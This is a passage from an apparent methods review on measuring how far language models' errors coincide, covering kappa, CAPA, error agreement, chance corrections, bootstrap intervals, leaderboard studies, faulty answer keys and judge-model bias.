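CAPA is then (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), as with kappa. If only the chosen answers are available ("hard" answers), each chosen option gets a probability of 1 and $a$ is the model's accuracy. V and W give the same answer on the 65 questions they both get right and on 12 of the questions they both get wrong, so observed agreement is 0.77. Expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58, so CAPA is 0.19 / 0.42 = 0.45. If every question had only two options, two wrong answers to the same question would always match, and CAPA with hard answers would equal error consistency.

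CAPA falls to 0.17 if V and W never choose the same distractor, and rises to 0.52 if they always do. If they choose the same one on 5 of the 15 shared misses, as expected from random choice, CAPA is still 0.29 because they miss the same questions more often than chance predicts. A positive value therefore doesn't show that two models tend to give the same wrong answers. The same-wrong-answer rate is needed to check that.

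Goel and colleagues also explain why they treat the two accuracies separately instead of pooling them, as Scott's pi would. For example, two models with accuracies of 20% and 80% might agree on half of a set of two-option questions. Pooling would treat them as two models with 50% accuracy, which would agree on half the questions by chance. But models with accuracies of 20% and 80% would agree on only 32% by chance, so the observed agreement is well above chance and kappa is 0.26.

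Using probabilities keeps information that is lost when only hard answers are compared. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models choose different answers though they are nearly identical. But with probabilities, an uncertain model doesn't fully agree even with itself. Suppose two identical models each give 0.6 to the correct option and 0.4 to the other on every question. Observed agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Values computed from probabilities are therefore not comparable with those computed from hard answers, and a paper should state which it used.

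For questions without answer options, Goel and colleagues recommend hard answers and assume that two independent models never give the same wrong answer by chance. Expected agreement is then the product of the accuracies, and V and W would score (0.77 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.48. The assumption seems too strict for mathematics, where a forgotten factor of two can give unrelated solvers the same wrong number.

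### Errors that a comparison would miss

Comparing two models' answers reveals a problem whenever they differ, so the dangerous cases are those where both models give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how often this happens among the questions that at least one model gets wrong. For V and W, it happens on 12 of 35 questions, or 0.34. On the other 23, the answers differ, which gives the user some warning.

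The figure is the product of two measures already introduced. Tieman and Markou call the overlap "joint failure" and the same-wrong-answer rate "error agreement":

$$\frac{15}{35} \times \frac{12}{15} = 0.43 \times 0.80 = 0.34$$

Reporting both factors is more informative than reporting only their product. A pair with a joint failure of 0.86 and an error agreement of 0.40 would also score 0.34. That pair nearly always fails together but usually gives different answers, so the user can see that something is wrong but has no correct answer to choose. With V and W, by contrast, one of the two models is right on 20 of the 35 questions.

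### Difficulty alone creates agreement

All the chance levels so far assume that a model is equally likely to fail on every question. No real benchmark is like that, and the assumption makes unrelated models look similar. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and two models are each 95% likely to get an easy question right and 45% likely to get a hard one right. Their errors are otherwise independent.

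| | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Observed agreement | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.705 |
| Expected agreement | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Kappa is 0 within each half but 0.30 overall. Both models miss about 15 questions in 100, while the formula predicts 9, and nearly all of the 15 are in the hard half. CAPA is about 0.17, so it has the same problem. The same-wrong-answer rate stays at one third as long as the models choose among the distractors at random.

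Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the measure is for. If a company wants to know how often a second model will catch the first one's errors, two models that fail on the same hard questions are a bad combination, whatever the reason. But a researcher looking for a specific weakness that two models share can't treat a kappa of 0.30 as evidence of one. *More Accurate, Less Human* describes error consistency as a measure of whether a model finds hard what people find hard, which seems a better description than "similar strategy".

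The obvious remedy is to compare models only on questions of similar difficulty, but this requires a measure of difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, uses the share of examinees nationwide who got each question wrong. It rejects measures taken from the models' own answers because these would define difficulty by the weaknesses under study. The objection is sound, but human difficulty only partly matches difficulty for models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 between the error rate across a group of models and human difficulty labels on two sets of competition problems. A researcher who adjusts only for human difficulty will therefore fail to account for much of what makes a question hard for models in general.

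Adjusting for other models' error rates on each question has the reverse problem, because it removes everything that models have in common, including any weakness they all share. The adjusted kappa shows whether two models are more alike than models usually are, which is useful for identifying closely related models. Reporting kappa with and without the adjustment would at least show how much of the agreement comes from questions that are hard for most models.

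### Distractors that tempt everyone

The same-wrong-answer rate has a comparable weakness, because its usual chance level assumes that all distractors are equally attractive, whereas good examiners write distractors that match common mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that failed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. If most models that miss a question choose option C, it is no surprise that V and W both chose C.

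Tieman and Markou estimate each question's chance level from the models outside the pair. Suppose that ten of the other models' answers to a question are wrong, and that eight of them are C, one is A and one is D. Pick two of the ten at random. The probability that they are the same is

$$\frac{8 \times 7}{10 \times 9} = 0.62$$

which is nearly twice the one third that random choice would give. The average over questions becomes the chance level for the pair. If it were 0.60 for V and W, their rate of 0.80 would cover (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = half of the possible agreement above chance, compared with 70% when the chance level is one third.

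On real benchmarks, Tieman and Markou found that two models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would by random choice. CAPA assumes random choice, so its values were higher than theirs for the same pairs. The two measures still rank pairs in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 across eight benchmarks, so either can be used to find the most similar pairs. The chance level matters for interpreting the size of a value or comparing values from different benchmarks.

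This correction doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, as Tieman and Markou note. They still calculate the chance level of joint failure from each model's overall error rate.

The correction can also remove too much. If the answer key is wrong, most good models will give the same "wrong" answer, so the estimated chance level will be close to 1 and the question will add almost nothing to the pair's excess agreement. The same happens when nearly all models share a misconception. This helps a researcher find two models that are unusually alike, but it hides faulty questions and widespread weaknesses. The uncorrected rate is better for finding those.

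### When a model's answers vary

Most models answer with some randomness, so a model may miss a question on one run and get it right on the next. A response matrix with one answer per cell doesn't capture this variation, which usually lowers the apparent agreement between models. In the example with easy and hard questions, two runs of either model would agree at a kappa of only 0.30, the same as the kappa between the two models. The kappa between two runs of the same model is therefore a useful comparison, because it shows how much agreement the randomness allows.

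Tieman and Markou collected five answers per model to each question and compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives 25 comparisons. Suppose model V gives the wrong answer C three times and the right answer twice, while model W gives C twice and the right answer three times. Keeping only each model's most common answer would record V as wrong and W as right. In the 25 comparisons, both answers are right in 6 and at least one is wrong in the other 19. Both are wrong in 6 of those 19, and both are C each time, so joint failure on this question is 6/19 and error agreement is 6/6.

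*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation from persistent errors. It tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its average for that question, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. The average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme questions. Asking one model many times therefore averages out its random errors but leaves the errors it shares with other models.

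The study also found that combining runs that used different versions of the prompt can produce misleading correlations. When the researchers ignored these differences, answers from the same run of one model appeared to correlate at up to 0.65, because they shared the effect of the prompt. Researchers should therefore keep the prompt and settings fixed across runs, or analyse each version separately.

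### How uncertain the values are

Kappa depends on a fairly small number of questions. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. For V and W, it would work like this:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep the two models' marks for each question together.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

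The standard large-sample formula, which should come close to the bootstrap here, gives a range of about 0.28 to 0.67. The same-wrong-answer rate is just as uncertain because it rests on only 15 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%. That interval rules out random choice among the distractors, but it doesn't rule out a chance level of 60% caused by tempting distractors.

Klein and colleagues show that with 400 questions, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.5 is still about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 questions, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they applied their method to Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares vision models with the brain and with human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have ranked second in agreement with people. Bootstrap values of kappa also tend to be too low when there are few questions and accuracies are very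 high or very low, because one of the models makes no errors in some resampled sets, which makes kappa 0.

Many benchmarks can't meet these conditions for strong models. Tieman and Markou required each pair of models to have at least 30 questions that one or both got wrong. On their 90 AIME problems, only 562 of 703 pairs qualified.

Dropping easy questions to reach the recommended accuracy distorts kappa badly if the questions are chosen by the results of the models being compared. Removing the 65 questions that V and W both got right would lower kappa from 0.47 to −0.27, although no answer had changed. A benchmark has a similar problem for certain models if its makers kept only questions that those models had missed. It is safer to choose a harder benchmark, or to select questions by a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the compared models' results.

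The bootstrap also assumes that the questions are independent. If a benchmark contains ten versions of one problem with different numbers, the bootstrap should draw or omit all ten together. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test, which simulates pairs of independent models with accuracies close to the observed ones and counts how often their kappa is at least as far from zero as the real one. A low p-value shows that the errors are not independent, but only in a narrow sense. Each simulated model is equally likely to fail on every question, so the test will also reject independence when difficulty is the only thing two models share. With 1,000 questions, the two models in the easy-and-hard example would test as significantly similar nearly every time.

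### Many pairs from few models

A study of 38 models has 703 pairs, which looks like a large sample, but every model appears in 37 of them. If one model has unusual errors, all 37 of its kappas will be low. Tieman and Markou describe a pair's value as an overall average, plus one effect for each of the two models, plus a remainder that belongs to the pair. The uncertainty of the average over all pairs of $M$ models is then

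$$\text{variance} = \frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the model effects and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remainders. The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows, however many pairs they form. In Tieman and Markou's data, 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared errors came from the individual models. With those shares, the formula makes an average over 703 pairs about as precise as an average over 22 to 31 unrelated pairs. Someone who treated the pairs as independent would report intervals about five times too narrow.

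Tieman and Markou therefore resample models instead of pairs. They draw 38 models at random, allowing repeats, form every pair of different models in the sample, and recalculate the result. They do this 2,000 times. In 300 simulations with no real association, the resulting 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, so the method is if anything slightly cautious. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of questions, and a claim about models and benchmarks in general would need to account for both.

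Comparing the separate intervals of two kappas can be misleading, for instance when testing whether V is more similar to W or to U. Both kappas use V's answers to the same questions, so their intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. It is better to calculate both kappas on each resampled set of questions and look at the interval for their difference.

### Which measure to use

The chance values in this table assume equally difficult questions and equally attractive distractors.

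| What someone wants to know | Measure | V and W | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do both models fail? | Share of questions both miss | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Do they miss the same questions more than their accuracies predict? | Error consistency | 0.47 | 0 |
| How much do correlated errors add to the share both miss? | Error correlation, used in the identity | 0.49 | 0 |
| How close is the overlap to the most their accuracies allow? | Error correlation divided by its maximum | 0.64 | 0 |
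| When at least one is wrong, how often are both? | Joint failure (overlap) | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| When both are wrong, do they give the same answer? | Same-wrong-answer rate (error agreement) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Do all their answers, right and wrong, coincide more than their accuracies predict? | CAPA with hard answers | 0.45 | 0 |
| When at least one is wrong, how often would comparing their answers reveal nothing? | Joint failure × error agreement | 0.34 | 0.05 |

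## What comparisons of many models have found

Two models picked from a leaderboard usually share more wrong answers than they would if they chose among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues showed this with two leaderboards that publish each model's answer to each question. They used 349 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, and 71 models from 15 companies on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where questions had four.

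| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 |
| Mean same-wrong-answer rate | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Rate expected from random choice | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Pairs above that rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The two means are closer after correcting for chance agreement, which is more common with four options than with ten. The models reached 34% and 40% of the possible agreement above chance.

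Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a pair of models predict its rate. On Hugging Face, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher if the two came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and architecture was often unknown.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts a rate of 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above the average accuracy and 0.52 if both are one standard deviation below. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.39, a difference smaller than the effect of a shared architecture.

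The effect of accuracy also depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression, this time taking the questions that at least one model in a pair missed and measuring the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy alone no longer predicted more shared errors, but models of similar accuracy still shared more errors than models of unequal accuracy, whether both were strong or both were weak. On HELM, more accurate pairs shared more errors by this measure too.

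### The capability trend

Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend using CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. They compared the answers of 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Excluding models from the same developer matters because one may be a retrained version of another. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models had clearly higher average CAPA. The trend also held within the benchmarks' subject categories and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

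Goel and colleagues conclude that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as capabilities increase, which would make it riskier to rely on one model to catch another's errors. Part of this trend seems unavoidable. A very weak model guesses on many questions, and random guesses can't agree with another model's errors more often than chance. Some of the increase in CAPA from the weakest group upwards therefore happens only because the better models have stopped guessing.

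The two studies are also not independent confirmations of each other, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard and its MMLU-Pro questions. Both papers date from 2025 and cover models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Thirty-eight models in 2026

Tieman and Markou tested whether the way models write ordinary chat responses predicts which ones will share wrong answers on unrelated tests. They used a newer collection of 38 models from 20 providers, including versions of GPT-5.6, and ran each question five times. The questions came from ten families of benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam.

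Researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To compare two responses, they measured how much space a compression program saved by storing them together instead of separately. The program saves more space when the responses have similar phrasing and structure. Length and the mix of characters also affect the savings, so they repeated the calculation with the characters scrambled and removed the part of the original result that the scrambled version predicted. They treated the remainder as a measure of how differently two models construct their responses.

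More diverse pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers. The mean partial correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjustment for the models' accuracies and for how much their responses differed in meaning. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. The correlation was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340).

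A correlation of −0.216 is modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how the pairs rank. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured meaning with two stronger programs, though both intervals still excluded zero.

The gains from using this measure to choose models were small too. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared them with random groups of similar accuracy. These were the results per 100 questions when at least three of the five models had to agree on an answer:

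| | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing diverse models removed about one wrong answer in ten and added less than one correct answer per 100 questions. This gain may be worth having when it costs nothing extra. Because Tieman and Markou held accuracy fixed, their result doesn't show whether the capability trend of 2025 has continued among newer models.

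### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Results on the Colombian law benchmark are less encouraging for voting. Its multiple-choice part has 305 questions with four options each, and the 15 models tested on it in 2026 scored between 57.7% (Command R) and 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the vote's poor result to shared misconceptions, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

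The 87% figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. It seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular distractor, averaged over questions. If so, a question that only one model misses counts as 100%, and questions that two models miss would average 67% even if both chose distractors at random, because the most popular distractor would always account for at least half of the failures. The models probably do favour the same distractors, but the excess over chance is smaller than a comparison with one third would suggest.

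Although the vote lost to Gemini, the best model, it beat 11 of the 15 models and scored nearly ten points above their average of 74.6%. It lost partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. But if models with these accuracies had failed independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, rather than 84.3%. Most of that gap comes from models failing on the same questions, either because they share misconceptions or because some questions are hard for all of them.

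Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that majority voting works poorly when the models differ in accuracy. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier benchmarks. Voting did better with models of similar accuracy. In one of the two settings tested, three different such models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

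The paper on Colombian law interprets the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. But 15 programs choosing at random would do just as well. Each has a 75% chance of missing a question, so the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{15} = 98.7\%$$

The models know far more than random programs, but with this many models and four options, a figure near 98% gives almost no information about what they know.

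Chen asked models the same 79 GPQA-Diamond questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed the same 10 questions, an all-wrong rate of 12.7%. A panel of five judge models graded the free responses, so part of the increase may come from grading errors, or from questions that are ambiguous without their options. Even so, a low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean that any of the models could have answered without the options.

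Some of the shared failures on Colombian law were not the models' fault either. Among the ten hardest questions, two asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. All of these problems can make many models fail together, but only the last is a gap in the models' knowledge, and none is a misconception.

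### How wrong keys make strong models look alike

If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong and appear to have made the same mistake. This affects strong models most because they are more likely to answer correctly. They also make fewer real errors, so questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent failures.

A hypothetical benchmark shows how large the effect can be. It has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Two strong models each know the correct answer to 90% of the questions, and two weak models each know it for 50%. When the models don't know the correct answer, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three incorrect options, so no two models share a weakness.

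| | Two strong models | Two weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which both are marked wrong | 56 | 272 |
| Of these, questions with a wrong key | 47 | 35 |
| Questions with the same "wrong" answer | 44 | 94 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| CAPA | 0.28 | 0.02 |

With a correct key, the rate would be 0.33 and CAPA would be 0 for both pairs. The wrong keys barely affect the weak models but make the strong ones look very similar, the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues reported. Even with only 10 wrong keys in 1,000, the strong models' rate would be 0.59. The effect would usually be smaller on a real benchmark, where two strong models genuinely miss more of the same questions, so wrong keys make up a smaller share of their joint failures.

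Wrong labels do much less harm to a ranking. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the speed and memory use of programs, points out that a wrong label lowers all the models' scores together, so its effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. A benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models but have too many wrong labels to measure how far their errors agree.

Both 2025 studies relied on MMLU-Pro, whose creators attributed about 2% of GPT-4o's errors to faulty annotation. That share should be higher for a model that makes fewer mistakes of its own. Repeating the analysis on other benchmarks may not avoid the problem if they reuse the same questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found faulty MMLU-Pro answer keys and GSM8K errors reappearing in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

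But wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlated errors on a curated set of simple claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", which should contain almost no labelling mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors still averaged 0.28 for their stated verdicts and 0.36 for verdicts read from their internal activations. On TruthfulQA, which the researchers consider the noisiest of their five datasets, the correlations were lower, at 0.24 and 0.19. This shows that models can share errors even when the answer key is right. These correlations don't show whether the agreement grows with capability.

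Repeating the capability analysis on questions with checked answer keys would directly test how much wrong keys contribute to the trend. No one appears to have published such an analysis, although much of the material exists. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) provides cleaned versions of several benchmarks and describes MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU that 14 human experts re-annotated. HELM's questions come from MMLU, so researchers could match the published answers to the corrected keys and rerun Kim and colleagues' regression. If the effect of accuracy shrank sharply, wrong keys would explain much of the trend.

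### Harder questions and more tempting distractors

Correcting the answer keys would still leave another problem. As models improve, their remaining errors fall on harder questions, which often have a wrong option that matches a common mistake.

Suppose that half the questions on a test have three equally weak distractors. The other half have a trap, a distractor that attracts 80% of wrong answers, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that both miss a question choose the same distractor a third of the time if the question has no trap and 66% of the time if it has one ($0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$).

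Two weak models that miss half the questions of each kind will have a same-wrong-answer rate of about 0.50, while two strong models that miss 2% of the ordinary questions and 20% of those with traps will have a rate of about 0.66. The rate rises because the strong models make few errors on ordinary questions, even though the models' chances of agreeing on any particular missed question are the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for hard questions or for wrong answers that are closer to being right.

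In this example, any two equally capable models would share that many errors no matter how differently they worked, so the higher rate is not evidence that models are converging.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) tested this explanation on data from the same two leaderboards, including 451 mostly open models from Hugging Face. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses a model's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers first assumed that all questions were equally difficult and measured how much the models' results still correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations became much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

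This is the strongest evidence against interpreting the raw agreement as weaknesses specific to certain pairs of models. Models may still have weaknesses in common, because an adjustment based on their own results also removes any misconception they all share.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of their trend. But mixing easy and hard questions can create similarity even if similarity doesn't rise with difficulty. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half, kappa was 0 in both halves and 0.30 overall. A better check would compare the trend before and after adjusting for the mix of easy and hard questions.

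Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali gave credit only if a model was right with every arrangement of the options, the part that came from guessing disappeared. The rest was barely significant, and Ali linked it to the same model and to two pairs of near-duplicates. A pattern across many models may therefore come from only a few of them.

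### Provider and family as guides to independence

People who want independent answers often choose models from different companies. This helps a little. Chen and Gorbett and colleagues both found lower error correlations between families, where a family usually means the models of one developer:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixture of benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
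| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The differences are small compared with the correlation that remains between families. They may partly reflect model size, since Gorbett and colleagues found no clear difference when they compared only pairs of similarly sized models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, which studied rough numerical estimates, found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

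With the second type of classifier, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs within a family, despite the lower correlation. With the first type, they shared slightly fewer (8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% within families). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which pair was chosen mattered far more than whether its members came from different families.

Questions that only one model family fails seem to be rare. *RankLLM* (2026) examined the results of 30 models on 35,550 questions, giving more weight to failures by strong models. On 246 questions (0.69%), at least two models from one family failed and that family accounted for over 90% of the weighted failures. None of these questions was among the 1,000 hardest, partly because a question that most models fail can't meet this definition. The 90% threshold also excludes weaknesses that are merely more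 common in one family.

In the study of Colombian law, models reportedly clustered by capability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the study measured similarity by how often two models chose the same option, right or wrong. Opus and Gemini were each right so often that they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, while the minimum for Opus and Sonnet was 67%. Clusters based on this measure will tend to follow accuracy even if models from the same company tend to make the same errors.

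Models from different companies can also be closely related, so choosing models by company doesn't ensure that they are independent. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. They gave different wrong answers on only about four questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

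A different provider is therefore a reasonable first choice when two candidates are equally accurate, but a difference in provider is only weak evidence that the models' errors will differ. It is safer to compare the two models' answers on questions from the intended kind of work, using answer keys that someone has checked.

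## Allowing for shared errors when models grade models

Many benchmark questions are not multiple choice, and a program cannot check a proof or an explanation against an answer key. Researchers often have a judge model grade such answers, sometimes without giving it a key. The judge's mistakes then affect the grades in the response matrix, and these mistakes are likely to overlap with those of the models it grades.

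Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the judge works the problem out for itself and gets 15:

| Model | Answer | In fact | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | wrong | right |
| Q | 15 | wrong | right |
| R | 12 | right | wrong |
| S | 20 | wrong | wrong |

P and Q fail in the same way, but the response matrix records both as successes. R solved the problem but gets the same mark as S. If all the other models had answered 15, R's correct answer would look like an idiosyncratic failure.

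Models V and W from the earlier example show what this does to a whole score. V is right on 80 of 100 questions and W on 70, and they give the same answer to 77 (65 right and 12 wrong). If V's answers served as the key, W would score 77%, which is seven points too high, because V would accept 12 wrong answers and reject only 5 right ones. If W's answers served as the key, V would also score 77%, three points too low, because W would accept the same 12 errors but reject 15 right answers. In general,

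$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

### Judges and the models that resemble them

Kim and colleagues did this calculation with real leaderboards. As judges, they used the most accurate model from each company on HELM and the most accurate with each architecture on Hugging Face, and they marked the other models against each judge's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Models from the judge's own company or architecture tended to gain the most. The extreme case is text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, the near-identical pair on HELM. Each would score over 99.8% with the other as judge, although both are right only about 78% of the time.

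But a judge can overrate weak models without sharing their errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with a true accuracy of 50% then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 84%. The judge overrates the weak model because more of that model's answers are wrong and can be accepted by mistake. To detect the effect of shared errors, researchers have to compare models of similar accuracy that differ in how closely they resemble the judge.

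Goel and colleagues did this with nine judges and 39 models. They selected 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer choices, and each model answered them once with the choices and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

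Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this correlation, since more capable models also tend to resemble capable judges. When adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

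The lowest of the nine correlations is uncertain, because with 39 models its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.60. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in those answers. The Qwen and Llama scores are harder to explain that way. Among the Qwen and Llama models, larger judges showed a weaker effect, but both Gemma judges had correlations of 0.65.

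Giving the judge an answer key should remove most, but perhaps not all, of the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judge models often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in different reference answers, so the result doesn't show how often judges override a correct key in normal use. Checking a sample of cases where the judge's mark departs from the key would show whether this happens on a particular benchmark.

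### Errors that stay the same

When there is no answer key, a common substitute is to ask the same question in several ways and trust the answers that don't change. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this on four sets of financial questions, three from professional exams and one that requires calculations from company tables. They applied up to ten kinds of change to each question, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing or translating, with three variants of each kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants.

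Each observation in the study combines a question with one kind of change. The consistency score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated 0.8 or more as high:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones, so consistency is a useful signal. But 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, so keeping only consistent answers would also keep most of the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

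A check based on agreement can't find such errors because it only compares answers with each other. A model that has learned a wrong formula will apply it to every wording of the question, and its answers will agree as well as if the formula were right. Asking more times doesn't help, and raising the agreement threshold barely does. Even when Zhang and colleagues required perfect consistency, consistent errors fell only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations.

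Asking a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first model's. On the 4,264 observations available for both models, Zhang and colleagues expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. They found 159 on which both were consistently wrong, and report this as 3.54 times the expected number. However, the expected number seems to cover all errors, and both models were wrong on 282 observations, more than six times the expected number. Some of this excess must come from questions that are hard for any model.

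The count of 1,213 consistent errors also overstates the evidence. One wrong belief about one question can be counted under all ten kinds of change, so these errors come from far fewer separate mistakes. Some may not be mistakes, because if the answer key is wrong, both models would be marked wrong each time they gave the correct answer.

### Asking for a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find some shared errors without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if no one has checked which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

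In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the models' shared error is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. These 6 contradictions show that the shared error is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is consistent and looks just like a correct answer.

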